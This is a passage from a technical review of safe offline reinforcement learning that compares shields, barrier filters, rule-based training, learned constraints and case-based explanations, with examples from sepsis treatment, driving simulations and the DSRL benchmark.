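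Rieder and colleagues show this on Frozen Lake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes. Each move has a 5% chance of going in the wrong direction, and the threshold is 0.075. At one position near a hole, the shield blocks a move north because the paths in the third tree have a total probability of 0.08. The true risk may be higher, since the method stops adding paths once the total passes the threshold. A reader can see from the tree that the threshold was passed, but only the person who set it can justify choosing 0.075.

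### How much smaller the trees are

A shield is normally a large table that lists the permitted actions for every state. Rieder and colleagues compared the size of that table with the size of their trees on four simulated highway tasks, in which a car must keep a safe distance from other vehicles.

| Highway task | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first-level tree | Average nodes in a second-level tree |
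|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, changeable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, changeable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

(For the hardest task, the paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes: just under 70 nodes for the first level and an average of 36 for the second.)

Most of the reduction in size comes from using a tree instead of a table. On the hardest task, a single tree is about 400 times smaller than the table, and splitting it into levels gives a further reduction of about five times for any one question. Even that figure may overstate the benefit of splitting, because a person who wants to understand one decision reads only a single path through the tree. If the trees were balanced, a path through the single tree would take about eight tests, and a path through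 the first two levels would take nine or ten. Splitting does give the operator a useful piece of information halfway through, that the state is critical.

The levels also save little reading for a regulator who wants to review the whole shield. A tree with 57 nodes has 29 end points, and each critical or dangerous one needs its own second-level tree. If 12 were critical or dangerous, the second-level trees would have about 540 nodes in total, nearly as many as the single tree.

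Small trees also depend on well-chosen questions. Rieder and colleagues wrote many of these by hand, such as how much distance would remain if the car accelerated. They report that one more handmade question would shrink the largest tree drastically, but that writing it takes detailed knowledge of the task. For sepsis, a comparable question might be how much more fluid a patient can tolerate, which is much harder to calculate than the distance between two cars. Tree size also depends on the layout of the task. On Frozen Lake, the trees stayed small when holes covered about 4% of the grid, but grew with the size of the grid when holes covered about 20%.

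Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by tree size and left a user study to future work. It is therefore still unknown whether operators understand a shield better with these trees or notice when it is wrong.

A shield can be wrong. On the hardest highway task, the threshold was zero, so the shield should have prevented every crash. The shielded car still crashed a few times in training because the model of the highway was not completely accurate. For at least some of those crashes, the trees would presumably have listed the car's last actions as safe.

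### Computing a shield from records

The developers of that shield could write down how cars move. The main objection to using shields offline is that nobody can write down the probability that a given dose will move a given patient from one state to another. A hospital would have to estimate these probabilities from its records, as with SPOT. If the hospital underestimates the risk of a rare dose, the shield will permit the dose, and an exact explanation of the shield will contain the same error.

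Hamel-De le Court and colleagues confirm that a shield built on single best estimates can violate its safety limit. They replace each estimate with a range that very probably contains the true value and assume the worst values within those ranges. They build the shield from sampled data but train the policy online.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do both steps with a fixed dataset. They place a margin on either side of each estimated probability:

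$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where N is the number of times the records contain that action in that state, and δ is the accepted chance that this particular range is wrong. They then calculate the worst-case risk of each action and remove the actions whose risk is too high, both from the behaviour policy and from any improvement on it. In their experiments, all the ranges together were correct with a probability of at least 90%.

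The experiments used four simulated tasks with between 26 and about 118,000 states, and each experiment was repeated 1,000 times. The shield helped most when data were scarce. On the largest task, a version of the game Pac-Man, the worst 1% of runs with a shield did better than the average run without one. With little data on Frozen Lake, the shielded policies avoided the holes but never reached the goal. An agent in that simulation loses nothing by standing still, but a similarly cautious policy for treating sepsis could let patients die from lack of treatment.

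The margins would be very wide for sepsis. The AI Clinician has 750 states and 25 actions. Suppose each combination of state and action could lead to four different states, making 75,000 transitions, and the accepted 10% chance of error is split equally among them. If 190 patients in the same state received the same dose and 20% of them moved to a dangerous state, the margin would be 19 percentage points, so the true figure could be from 1% to 39%. A margin of 5 points would take about 2,800 records for that combination. Komorowski and colleagues' 17,083 admissions, with at most 18 decisions each, provide an average of at most about 16 records per combination. Galesloot and colleagues point out that other statistical methods may give tighter ranges, but these would have to be far tighter. The method also requires the designers to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

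With only two records of a dose, the margin is larger than 1, so the data rule out nothing and the shield blocks the dose. As with CPQ, a doctor can't tell a harmful dose from an unrecorded one, but developers could separate the two by calculating the best-case risk as well as the worst-case risk. A dose is known to be dangerous if its risk is between 0.3 and 0.5, but its risk is unknown if the range runs from 0 to 1. Developers could also build Rieder and colleagues' trees on this kind of shield, since the trees need only a model and a safety rule. Galesloot and colleagues did not test any explanations.

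### Learning the safety filter itself

A table of states is impractical when the state consists of many continuous measurements. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, train a neural network offline to do a similar job. The designers first write a function ℓ that is negative whenever the system has failed. For a vehicle, it might be the distance to an obstacle minus the smallest acceptable distance. The network then learns a *barrier*, B, which looks ahead:

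$$B(x_t)=\min\{\ell(x_t),\,\max B(x_{t+1})\}$$

This barrier is in effect FISOR's hazard critic with the sign reversed, so it gives the smallest safety margin ahead instead of the worst violation. Suppose designers required an oxygen saturation of at least 92%, and a patient's readings under the best available treatment would be 95, 93, 90 and 96. The margins are 3, 1, −2 and 4, so the barrier is −2 at the start, although the patient looks fine then. To avoid guessing about unrecorded actions, training gives extra weight to the better outcomes in the records instead of searching over all possible actions.

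In use, another policy proposes an action, u_ref, and the filter changes it as little as possible:

$$\min_u \lVert u-u_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot B(x,u)+\kappa(B(x))\ge 0$$

Ḃ is the rate at which the barrier changes, and κ is an increasing function that the designers choose. The condition lets the barrier fall quickly when it is high but only slowly near zero.

A person can read the definition of failure, the condition and the size of the correction. An operator could learn, for example, that the policy proposed a sharp left turn and the filter halved it. But the barrier and the model that predicts how each action will change it are both neural networks. An operator who asks why half the turn was safe and the full turn was not gets two numbers from these networks. The method has no equivalent of Rieder and colleagues' third tree, which shows the crash that would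 have followed.

In simulation, a vehicle that copied its training data avoided an obstacle in 48.92% of episodes, and adding the filter raised this to 98.28%. FISOR, which has no separate filter, reached 95.78%. When Tayal and colleagues gave the filter the true equations of motion instead of a learned model, the vehicle avoided the obstacle in 99.52% of episodes, so errors in the learned model probably account for most of the remaining failures. They prove that the condition guarantees safety for one step if the barrier and the equations are exact, but caution that the learned barrier is not a formally verified certificate. An operator might therefore have seen the condition satisfied at every step of an episode that ended in a collision.

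### Rules that act only during training

A shield or filter operates while the system is in use. Other methods apply a readable rule during training, which makes it less certain that the finished policy follows the rule.

"Safety comes before performance" is a very simple rule. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy offline by following a fixed order of priorities. In one driving task, it first adjusts the policy to reduce crashes, then to reduce speeding, and finally to raise reward. Anyone can read and debate this order, and it is easier to choose than a set of weights. Yang and colleagues tried penalties for crashing that were 10 to 5,000 times the penalty for speeding, and none produced a satisfactory policy.

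The finished policy is still a neural network, and it doesn't consult the order when it acts. The order isn't strict even in training. If the last stage considered only reward, the network could forget what it had learned about safety, so Yang and colleagues bring back a Lagrange multiplier. In the version with a single cost, this stage copies each recorded action with a weight of

$$e^{\beta A_r-\lambda A_c}$$

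where A_r is the extra reward the action earns compared with the average in that state, A_c is its extra cost, and β and λ set the importance of each. If both are 1, an action with an extra reward of 3 and an extra cost of 1 gets a weight of e² ≈ 7.4, so the policy learns to favour it. This is the same exchange between benefit and harm that the ranking was supposed to replace.

"Safety first" also means less here than most people would expect. The formal goal is to maximize reward among policies that stay within the cost limit, not to keep harm as low as possible. The method kept its average cost within the limit on all 12 simulated robot tasks in the main comparison, which is a good result. But on the hopping robot, it scored 0.70 for reward and used half of the cost limit, while Koirala and colleagues' method scored 0.69 at no cost. A doctor told that a system ranked safety above benefit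 would probably expect it to behave like the second method.

Some rules concern a whole course of treatment, such as "never double the dose in one step, and eventually stop the drug". *Temporal logic* is a formal language for such rules. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use it to train transformers offline. One of their rules is

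$$G(\neg\text{bomb})\wedge F(\text{goal})$$

which means "always avoid bombs, and eventually reach a goal". A standard procedure converts the rule into an automaton, a small diagram that tracks whether a sequence of events has obeyed the rule so far. During training, the transformer generates sample sequences, and the automaton gives the probability that they satisfy the rule. The training objective combines this probability with the usual aim of predicting the recorded data, and a setting between 0 and 1 determines how much the rule counts.

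The method requires no model of the environment, and it can handle the word "eventually". A shield for safety rules can't, because no single action breaks a promise to stop a drug eventually. In return, the method gives no guarantee. Ansarifard and colleagues tested two kinds of transformer on a small grid with bombs and goals:

| Transformer | Rule | Obeyed the rule without the extra training | Obeyed the rule with it |
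|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | Avoid bombs | 0% | 100% |
| Decision Transformer | Avoid bombs and reach a goal | 0% | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer | Avoid bombs | 35.3% | 49.9% |
| Trajectory Transformer | Avoid bombs and reach a goal | 1.8% | 4.7% |

The table shows the best setting for each case, and the results depended heavily on the setting. The rule had no effect on the Decision Transformer at settings up to 0.4. At 0.6, the model avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, and it did both only at 0.8. Ansarifard and colleagues don't yet know why the Trajectory Transformer improved so much less.

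In all four cases, a person can read the rule and the automaton but can't see why the transformer acts as it does. For the Trajectory Transformer, the explanation "it avoids bombs because the rule forbids them" would be false about half the time. The automaton is more useful for checking what happened. Given a patient's treatment history, it could identify the exact step where the system broke the rule, whatever the reason.

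### Inferring the rules from what doctors did

All these methods need someone to write the safety rule or the cost. The policy that gave almost no vasopressor showed that this is difficult in medicine. Fang and colleagues therefore try to infer the cost from doctors' decisions, assuming that doctors already respect limits they may not be able to state.

Their Constraint Transformer works entirely offline. One network learns to imitate the doctors and predict how patients respond, then generates treatments that differ from those in the records. A second network learns to give a low cost to the doctors' real treatments and a high cost to the generated ones. Because this second network takes the patient's history as input, it can assign different costs to the same dose in two patients whose current condition is identical. It also gives each earlier step a weight, and Fang and colleagues argue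 that these weights make the constraint more interpretable.

The weights show a doctor when something important happened, but not what it was. A large weight on the step at hour 12, for example, doesn't show whether the problem was the dose, the blood pressure or the change since hour 8. The rule remains inside a transformer, so a doctor can't read a limit from it or check whether it is medically sensible. In this respect it is worse than Fang and colleagues' simple cost, which was a bad rule but had faults anyone could see.

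Fang and colleagues report that policies trained with the learned cost recommended no excessive vasopressor doses and no sudden large changes in dose. This is weak evidence that the network learned the right limits, because the policy that gave almost no vasopressor would also avoid both. They also selected equal numbers of patients who had survived and patients who had died, and looked at the half whose actual doses were closest to the policy's. The share of survivors in that half was 8.85% higher than for a policy without constraints. But doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, so a policy that recommends low doses will tend to match the doses given to patients who were likely to survive anyway.

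Any method is also limited in what it can infer from good examples. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, note that different sets of constraints can explain the same behaviour. If doctors never gave more than two litres of fluid to patients with low oxygen, they may have been following a rule about fluid, oxygen or the combination of the two. They may also have had no such rule and never needed to give more.

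Papadopoulos and Vouros's system trains a network to estimate how closely a state resembles those in the demonstrations, and treats unfamiliar states as probably unsafe, instead of trying to recover the rules. It also learns partly by trial and error, so it can't be used on patients. The only explanation it could give for avoiding a state is that the experts were rarely in it. To judge whether that is a good reason, a doctor would need to see which cases the experts handled and how those turned out.

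## The view that each decision should be traced to recorded cases

An offline policy learns only from recorded data, so all its evidence for recommending a dose is in the records of past patients. The natural explanation may therefore be a list of the patients whose records led to the recommendation. Doctors already compare new patients with earlier ones, and judges cite earlier cases to justify rulings. A cited case is also easier to dispute than a critic's score. If a recommendation depends on three patients who were all much younger than the current one, the doctor has a specific reason to reject it.

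Recorded cases may support a decision, as precedents support a ruling, or they may have caused it, meaning that the policy would have chosen differently without them. The cases that support a decision need not be the ones that caused it.

### Scoring a treatment with a mix of past patients

In *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023) describe the Accountable Offline Controller (AOC), which consults recorded cases every time it acts. It learns offline, without a cost limit. They call a decision accountable if it has "a supportive basis" in the records. This meaning is narrower than the usual one because it doesn't identify anyone who must answer for the decision.

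The obvious method is to find the most similar patient who received each dose and compare those patients' outcomes, but similarity is hard to define. Patients' histories differ in length, and adding up the differences between their measurements would give irrelevant measurements as much weight as vital ones.

AOC therefore trains a network, b, to turn a candidate action and a patient's current measurements and history into a short list of numbers from which a linear formula, l, can predict the outcome. If a new case's numbers are halfway between those of two recorded cases, its predicted outcome is also halfway between theirs.

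For each candidate action, AOC looks for a few recorded cases whose weighted average matches the present case, and applies the same weights to their outcomes:

$$b_t\approx\sum_c w^c b^c,\qquad \hat v(a_t)=\sum_c w^c v^c,\qquad w^c\ge 0,\quad \sum_c w^c=1$$

Here b_t is the network's list of numbers for the present patient and candidate action, b^c is the list for recorded case c, v^c is the recorded value of what followed, and w^c is the weight of that case. Suppose AOC matches a patient and a proposed dose with three past cases:

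| Recorded case | Weight | Recorded value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.64 |

The dose scores 0.64. Because the weights are never negative and add up to 1, the score can't go above 0.9 or below 0.2, the best and worst values among the cited cases. An ordinary critic has no such restriction and could predict a better outcome than any patient had.

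Some cases don't match any mix of recorded ones. AOC measures the distance from b_t to the nearest possible mix, which Sun and colleagues call the residual, r. They prove that

$$|\,l(\hat b)-l(b_t)\,|\le \lVert l\rVert\, r$$

where b̂ is the nearest mix and ‖l‖ is the most that the predicted value can change per unit of distance. If ‖l‖ is 2 and the residual is 0.1, the prediction for the mix is within 0.2 of the prediction for the patient. This limits the error from imperfect matching, but both sides are the network's own predictions, so it doesn't show that either is right.

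In use, AOC follows four steps:

1. Draw 100 candidate actions at random.
2. For each one, find a small set of recorded cases that closely surrounds the present case, and calculate the weights.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the largest residuals.
4. Take the remaining candidate with the highest score.

The cited cases are part of the calculation, so they aren't a post-hoc explanation. They also show how much the outcomes varied. Three patients with values of 0.64 each would give the same score as the three in the table, but a doctor would have more reason to trust that score. Sun and colleagues advise caution when the outcomes of the cited cases differ widely.

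When v^c is the total reward that followed in the records, the score estimates what would happen if the patient received this dose now and ordinary care afterwards. For more complex tasks, Sun and colleagues suggest using a critic's prediction as v^c. The number beside each past patient would then be a prediction rather than a record of what happened to that patient.

The third step is less cautious than it looks because it always keeps half of the candidates, even if all of them are far from anything in the records. A fixed maximum for the residual, which appears in the formal definition of AOC, would let the system decline to recommend a dose.

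### How AOC performed

In Sun and colleagues' main test, the controller had to balance a simulated pendulum. Half of the records came from a version whose motor worked in reverse, so AOC had to infer from recent history which version it was controlling. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | 100,000 recorded steps | 600,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| AOC | −1.39 | −0.60 |
| Planning with a learned model | −1.50 | −1.41 |
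| Network trained with critics | −4.10 | −15.27 |
| Copying the records with a network | −422.77 | −126.74 |
| Copying the single nearest case | −557.07 | −512.71 |

AOC did at least as well as the opaque methods here and far better than the other case-based method. But the network trained with critics was a fairly weak baseline, because it used a standard method without the pessimism that offline learning usually needs.

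AOC needed both the mixing and the residual check. With 300,000 recorded steps, it scored −1.25 when it searched for a mix among the 20 nearest cases, but −510.39 with only the 10 nearest. When it kept 90% of the candidate actions instead of half, it scored −503.39. Shortening the explanation to the one or two most similar patients therefore risks much worse decisions.

On a spacecraft-landing task with a million recorded steps, AOC scored 253.71 and the network with critics scored 254.55. With 100,000 steps, AOC scored 100.77, below the recorded trajectories' average of 149.99. On a walking robot with four joint controls, random candidates were rarely good enough, and AOC scored −90.44. When a network that copied the records proposed the candidates instead, AOC scored 276.98, compared with 208.72 for that network alone. In that setup, the cited cases explain why AOC chose one candidate over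 the others, but not why the network proposed those candidates.

The explanations are clearest in a maze experiment. Four experts had each learned one route, and none of these routes led from AOC's starting point to its goal. AOC reached the goal in 92% of runs by joining two routes, and the cited cases showed which expert it was following at each point. Changing the mix of records changed the route. When Sun and colleagues kept only a quarter of one expert's trajectories, 17 of 100 runs used that expert's gate, compared with 76 of 100 when they included each trajectory from that expert four times.

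They present this as a way to adjust a policy to new guidelines without retraining it. For example, a hospital could stop AOC from citing patients treated under an outdated protocol. But those patients would still influence which cases count as similar unless the hospital also retrained the network.

The medical test used records of more than 6,000 patients on the general wards of a Californian hospital. The only decision was whether to use an oxygen therapy device. The researchers had no reward, so they built a version of AOC that imitates doctors by averaging the decisions in the cited cases. It predicted the doctors' choices about as accurately as a neural network did. As with Matsson and colleagues' decision trees, good imitation doesn't show that the system could improve on the doctors.

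The cited cases can also show that a patient is borderline. If cases with a total weight of 0.7 received oxygen and the rest didn't, the doctor can see that the records support both choices. The few nearest patients might all have received oxygen, so showing only them could hide this.

### Adding a cost limit

Sun and colleagues mention in one sentence that designers could adapt the value v to safety constraints, but they didn't try it. Later work, including *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), cites their paper, but nobody seems to have published a test of AOC with a cost limit.

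Each recorded case would have a cost as well as a value. If cases A, B and C had costs of 0, 1 and 4, the same weights would give a predicted cost of 0 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. If the limit were 1, AOC would reject the dose, and the doctor would see that most of the predicted harm came from case C.

For this to work, the network would have to learn to predict costs as well as rewards. Otherwise, it might match two patients with the same chance of survival but very different risks of harm.

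The cited cases can also hide rare harms, which is a more serious problem. Suppose a dose injures one patient in 50 and AOC cites five who received it. The chance that none of the five was injured is about 90%, so the explanation will usually make the dose look harmless. A hospital could reduce this risk by showing, next to the cited cases, the injury rate in a much larger group of patients who received the same dose.

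A safe offline policy may also avoid giving a patient a dose because the dose rarely appears in the records. The accurate explanation is then that no similar patient received it. No past case can illustrate this, so a system built to cite cases would need a separate way to report it.

### Retraining without some of the records

Finding the cases that caused a decision means asking what the policy would have done without them. As *TREX* (2026) notes, a reinforcement learning agent's decision typically results from a sequence of experiences, so researchers usually remove whole trajectories instead of single steps. Retraining once for every possible set of trajectories would take far too long. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, make it manageable by grouping them:

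1. Use a network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, and group trajectories with similar lists.
2. Retrain the policy without one group at a time, keeping all other settings the same.
3. In the state of interest, compare each new policy's action with the original one.
4. Pick the group whose removal changed the action most. If several tie, pick the one whose removal changes the dataset least.
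5. Show the three trajectories in that group that best fit the situation.

All the agents learned offline, without a cost limit. In a small grid world with 60 recorded trajectories, the method traced one move partly to trajectories that never passed through the agent's current square, which a list of similar cases would have left out. Distant cases can matter because a critic's prediction for one state depends on its predictions for the states that follow.

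The results were less convincing on Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine fights enemies and has to refill its oxygen. Removing any one of the eight groups changed the action in 90% to 94% of states, which gave little basis for singling out one group as the cause. The method attributed 57% of decisions to the two groups whose removal changed the dataset least. The rule for choosing between groups may therefore have affected the explanations more than the agent's behaviour did. Two policies trained on the same records from different random starting points might also disagree often, and comparing them would show how much of the change was noise.

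Two teams have repeated the study. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) found that its main claims held only in part. Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) concluded that the method works but that people find its explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) points out that it can be hard to say what the trajectories in a group have in common.

A long trajectory can contain several kinds of behaviour, so *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) divides offline trajectories into shorter segments and attributes each action to those segments.

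### Tracing a decision to a recorded accident

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, come closest to using cases to explain safe behaviour. Their simulated car learned by driving, with penalties for dangerous events instead of a cost limit, but the explanations come entirely from a fixed log of its training. The car's policy is a table of predicted values, so replaying the log reproduces it exactly. They can therefore replay the log without an event, or with the event but not its penalty, and attribute any difference in the policy to that change.

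In one state, the car steered left and braked instead of driving straight. The table shows how much higher it rated this action than going straight under three versions of the log.

| Version of the log | Advantage of braking left |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6.14 |
| One accident kept, but without its penalty | 0.48 |
| The same accident removed | −1.49 |

The accident happened in training episode 435, when the car drove straight on from the same state and left the road. Without that one record, the car would have driven straight on again. Most of that record's effect came from the penalty, and the rest came from the accident ending the episode, which ruled out any further reward.

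Irfan and colleagues examined 47 decisions in this way. In 46 of them, removing a small group of bad experiences, or just their penalties, made the car switch to the alternative action. A single experience was enough in 25. Removing the same number of unrelated bad experiences never changed the decision.

These results probably overstate the importance of single accidents. Many of the car's choices on the full driving task were nearly ties, with a typical gap of 0.009 between the two best actions, so a tiny change could reverse them. Removing ordinary experiences in which the car had tried the alternative action in the same state also changed 6 of the 26 decisions where such experiences existed.

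The method is also exact only for tables. Irfan and colleagues expect that neural networks would need estimates of each record's influence, and that the fidelity of those estimates would have to be checked separately. A similar replay might be possible for the AI Clinician, whose policy is a table, but most offline safe methods use neural networks.

### Which patients an estimate depends on

A regulator may care less about a single dose than about the claim that a policy would save lives. That claim comes from off-policy evaluation, whose estimate can depend on very few patients. A low effective sample size indicates this dependence but doesn't identify the patients.

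Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, find those patients by calculating how the estimate would change without each record:

$$I_j=\hat v_{-j}-\hat v$$

where v̂ is the policy's estimated value and v̂₋ⱼ is the estimate without record j. Take the earlier ten patients, one with a weight of 91 and nine with a weight of 1. If the first survived (+100) and the others died (−100), the estimate is 82. Without the first patient it is −100, so that patient's influence is −182. For several kinds of estimate, Gottesman and colleagues derive formulas that give the exact influence of every record without repeating the whole evaluation each time.

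If removing a record would change the estimate of the policy's value by more than 5%, an expert judges whether the record is typical. Sometimes an influential record leads to a state where no similar patient received the action the policy would take next. The data then can't support an evaluation, even if the expert judges the record typical.

On a cancer simulator, the method flagged nothing when the estimate was within 1% of the truth. With less data, the estimate was off by 38%, and the method flagged a sequence that ended where the records ran out. It also flagged records in two other cases. In one, the estimate was off by 8% and the flagged patients had responded normally to treatment. In the other, it was off by 23% and the flagged patients were extreme outliers. A doctor could tell these two cases apart, but the influence scores alone don't distinguish them.

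Gottesman and colleagues then evaluated a policy for treating dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care. The policy recommends the most common treatment among the 50 most similar recorded situations. Of 6,863 recorded steps from 346 patients, the method flagged six for an intensive care doctor to review. One of them, which changed the estimate by 29%, showed a sudden, untreated fall in blood pressure in an otherwise stable and alert patient. The doctor decided this was either a faulty reading or a harmless brief dip. In another, the treatment was recorded one step too late, probably because of a wrong timestamp. After the researchers corrected the two records, neither was still influential.

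Reviewing six charts instead of 346 is a good use of a doctor's time. But removing one record at a time can miss errors that several records share. In the earlier example, two patients received a high dose and both lived. Removing either one leaves the estimated survival at 100%, so neither appears influential, although the estimate depends entirely on the pair. Gottesman and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation can pass their checks and still be wrong.

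### Opaque similarity, hidden causes and privacy

Rudin's objection to opaque models also applies to AOC's measure of similarity, which is a neural network. A doctor can see which patients AOC cited but not why the network rated them as similar. The network learns only to predict outcomes, so it might match a young patient with severe sepsis to an old patient with a mild case because their chances of survival are the same.

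Defenders can reply that the doctor can read the cited patients' charts and reject a bad match without understanding the network. This is an advantage over seeing only a score. But it doesn't help the doctor notice relevant patients the network left out. Another network trained on the same records might cite different patients who did much worse.

*Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) offers a partial solution. Its method selects a small set of typical patient histories, called prototypes, and models how doctors choose treatments by comparing each new patient with the prototypes. Experts could study the whole set in advance, but the comparison still relies on a learned measure of similarity. A hospital that wanted a readable measure could instead use a decision tree like Matsson and colleagues' and show past patients from the same leaf as the new patient.

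Unrecorded causes can make the cited cases misleading, just as they can bias off-policy estimates. If doctors gave less fluid to patients with unrecorded swelling who were already more likely to die, the cases will make giving less fluid look dangerous. Gottesman and colleagues' study shows that a doctor can sometimes find errors by reading individual cases, but both errors in that study left something odd in the chart. An unrecorded reason for a treatment may leave nothing odd for the doctor to notice, and a list of real patients could make the false comparison more persuasive.

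Finally, explaining one patient's treatment this way requires showing someone parts of other patients' records. The charts in Gottesman and colleagues' study included treatments, blood pressure, urine output and level of consciousness over time. Researchers have mostly avoided the privacy problem by using public datasets and simulators. A hospital could remove names and dates, but a rare combination of age, illness and treatment may still identify someone, and the closest matches for an unusual patient will tend to be unusual too. Showing group averages would protect patients better, but it would hide details like those that exposed the faulty blood pressure reading. A hospital could probably tell a family that three similar patients had done well on the same dose, but it could not easily give them the charts they would need to check that claim.

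## Must a better-performing policy be harder to interpret?

A hospital would have little reason to explain an opaque policy, or to cite past patients in support of it, if a readable policy worked just as well. According to a common argument, it can't:

1. Safe offline learning needs complex methods.
2. Complex methods produce complex policies.
3. People find complex policies harder to understand.
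4. So a policy that is safe and performs well will be hard to understand.

Liu and colleagues nearly make this argument in their DSRL benchmark paper, where they warn that algorithms "might become less interpretable" as they become more complex.

### Does safe offline learning need complex methods?

DSRL, first released in 2023, contains more than 75,000 recorded trajectories from its 38 tasks. Liu and colleagues trained each method under three cost limits per task and averaged the results. The simplest safe method they tried was behaviour cloning on only the trajectories that met the cost limit.

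| Method | Tasks within the limit (of 38) | Reward, Safety-Gymnasium | Reward, Bullet-Safety-Gym | Reward, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only the safe records | 31 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) | 21 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| CPQ | 20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | −0.06 |
| BEAR-Lag | 14 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| BCQ-Lag | 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
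| Copying all the records | 7 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

BEAR-Lag and BCQ-Lag each add a Lagrange multiplier to an existing offline method that trains critics. COptiDICE reweights the recorded data to resemble data from a better policy.

Copying the safe records met the limit on ten more tasks than any other method did. The methods that rely on critics often failed badly, and on one running task BCQ-Lag's cost was 18 times the limit. CPQ's total of 20 makes it look better than it was, because it includes all nine driving tasks, on which CPQ earned less reward than the worst trajectory in the records, presumably because the car barely drove.

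However, copying safe records usually earns less reward than CDT. On the 18 tasks where both stayed within the limit, CDT earned more on 15. If breaking the limit counts as losing, CDT wins on 18 tasks and safe copying on 15, with one tie and four tasks where both broke the limit. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that CDT outperforms safe copying on most tasks is therefore true only if breaking the limit doesn't count as losing.

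Copying probably performs better on DSRL than it would on hospital records. DSRL's records come from agents trained with other safe methods under many different cost limits, so they contain plenty of good, safe trajectories to copy. Intensive care records might contain few complete stays without a violation. But Liu and colleagues also tuned every method by running its policies in the simulator, which a hospital couldn't do. This probably helped the complex methods more, since they have more settings to tune.

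*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps to explain when copying is enough. With unlimited data, CDT's policy would be a reweighted copy of the behaviour policy:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(F\mid s,a)}{P(F\mid s)}$$

where π_β is the behaviour policy and F is the requested reward and cost. Suppose doctors gave a low dose to 80% of similar patients and a high dose to 20%. The requested outcome followed 10% of the low doses and 40% of the high ones, which is 16% of all cases. CDT would then give the low dose with probability 0.8 × 0.1/0.16 = 50%, and the high dose with the same probability.

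The paper also proves that the reward falls short of the request by at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

Here α is the smallest probability, over all starting states, that recorded practice achieves the requested outcome. H is the number of decisions, and ε measures how far the environment is from being fully predictable. If α falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the bound becomes about 25 times looser. The paper therefore adds critics and a cost penalty to CDT for datasets in which safe, high-reward trajectories are rare. So whether a method has to be complex depends partly on how many good examples the records contain.

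Some of the best newer methods still start by selecting records. Su and colleagues delete the unsafe trajectories, as safe copying does, and their method met the limit on 35 of the 38 tasks. They attribute much of its success to learning from all the remaining trajectories, instead of only those whose cost is close to the limit. In a simplified driving task with a speed limit of 10, a policy trained only on cars driving at exactly 10 often broke the limit, while one also trained on slower cars drove smoothly and stayed below it.

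*DexDICE* (2026) describes a method that uses ten safe trajectories and ten high-reward ones as examples, along with the rest of the data without reward or cost labels. It met the limit on 31 of 38 tasks and was the best safe method on 19. That 31 isn't comparable with the 31 for safe copying, because the data had been selected again. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) also selects records to copy. It certifies the selection where it can, and otherwise returns a cautious selection labeled as uncertified. A regulator might find this more useful than a higher reward.

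Newer methods earn more reward, and many also work under stricter cost limits. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* tests FOCAL with limits of 10 and 5, half the lowest limits in Liu and colleagues' comparison. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a limit of 5. The original comparison can hide failures at strict limits because it averages results over three limits. For example, if a method's policies incur a cost of 15 under limits of 10, 20 and 40, the cost is 150%, 75% and 38% of the limit. The average is 88%, so the task counts as safe even though the cost exceeds the strictest limit by half.

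### Does a complex method have to produce a complex policy?

Safe copying is the simplest method and it succeeds, but a hospital would find its policy about as hard to read as those of methods with several critics and a multiplier. In DSRL, every method except CDT trains an actor network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Depending on the task, such a network has roughly 68,000 to 133,000 parameters, or more.

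Complicated training can also produce a small policy if developers distil the trained network. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They took expert networks that other researchers had trained online for 16 tasks and distilled them into about 40,000 small policies: linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees whose tests use weighted sums of several variables, and very small networks.

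The small policies almost always matched the experts on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and video games. Some still solved Pong, where 20 numbers describe the state, and a running-robot task, where the state has 17 numbers. None solved the submarine game Seaquest, where the state has 180. A small policy might still be able to solve Seaquest, since Kohler and colleagues looked only for policies that imitate one expert. SYMPOL instead trains decision trees directly, and its trees did much better at swinging up a pendulum than trees distilled from a network.

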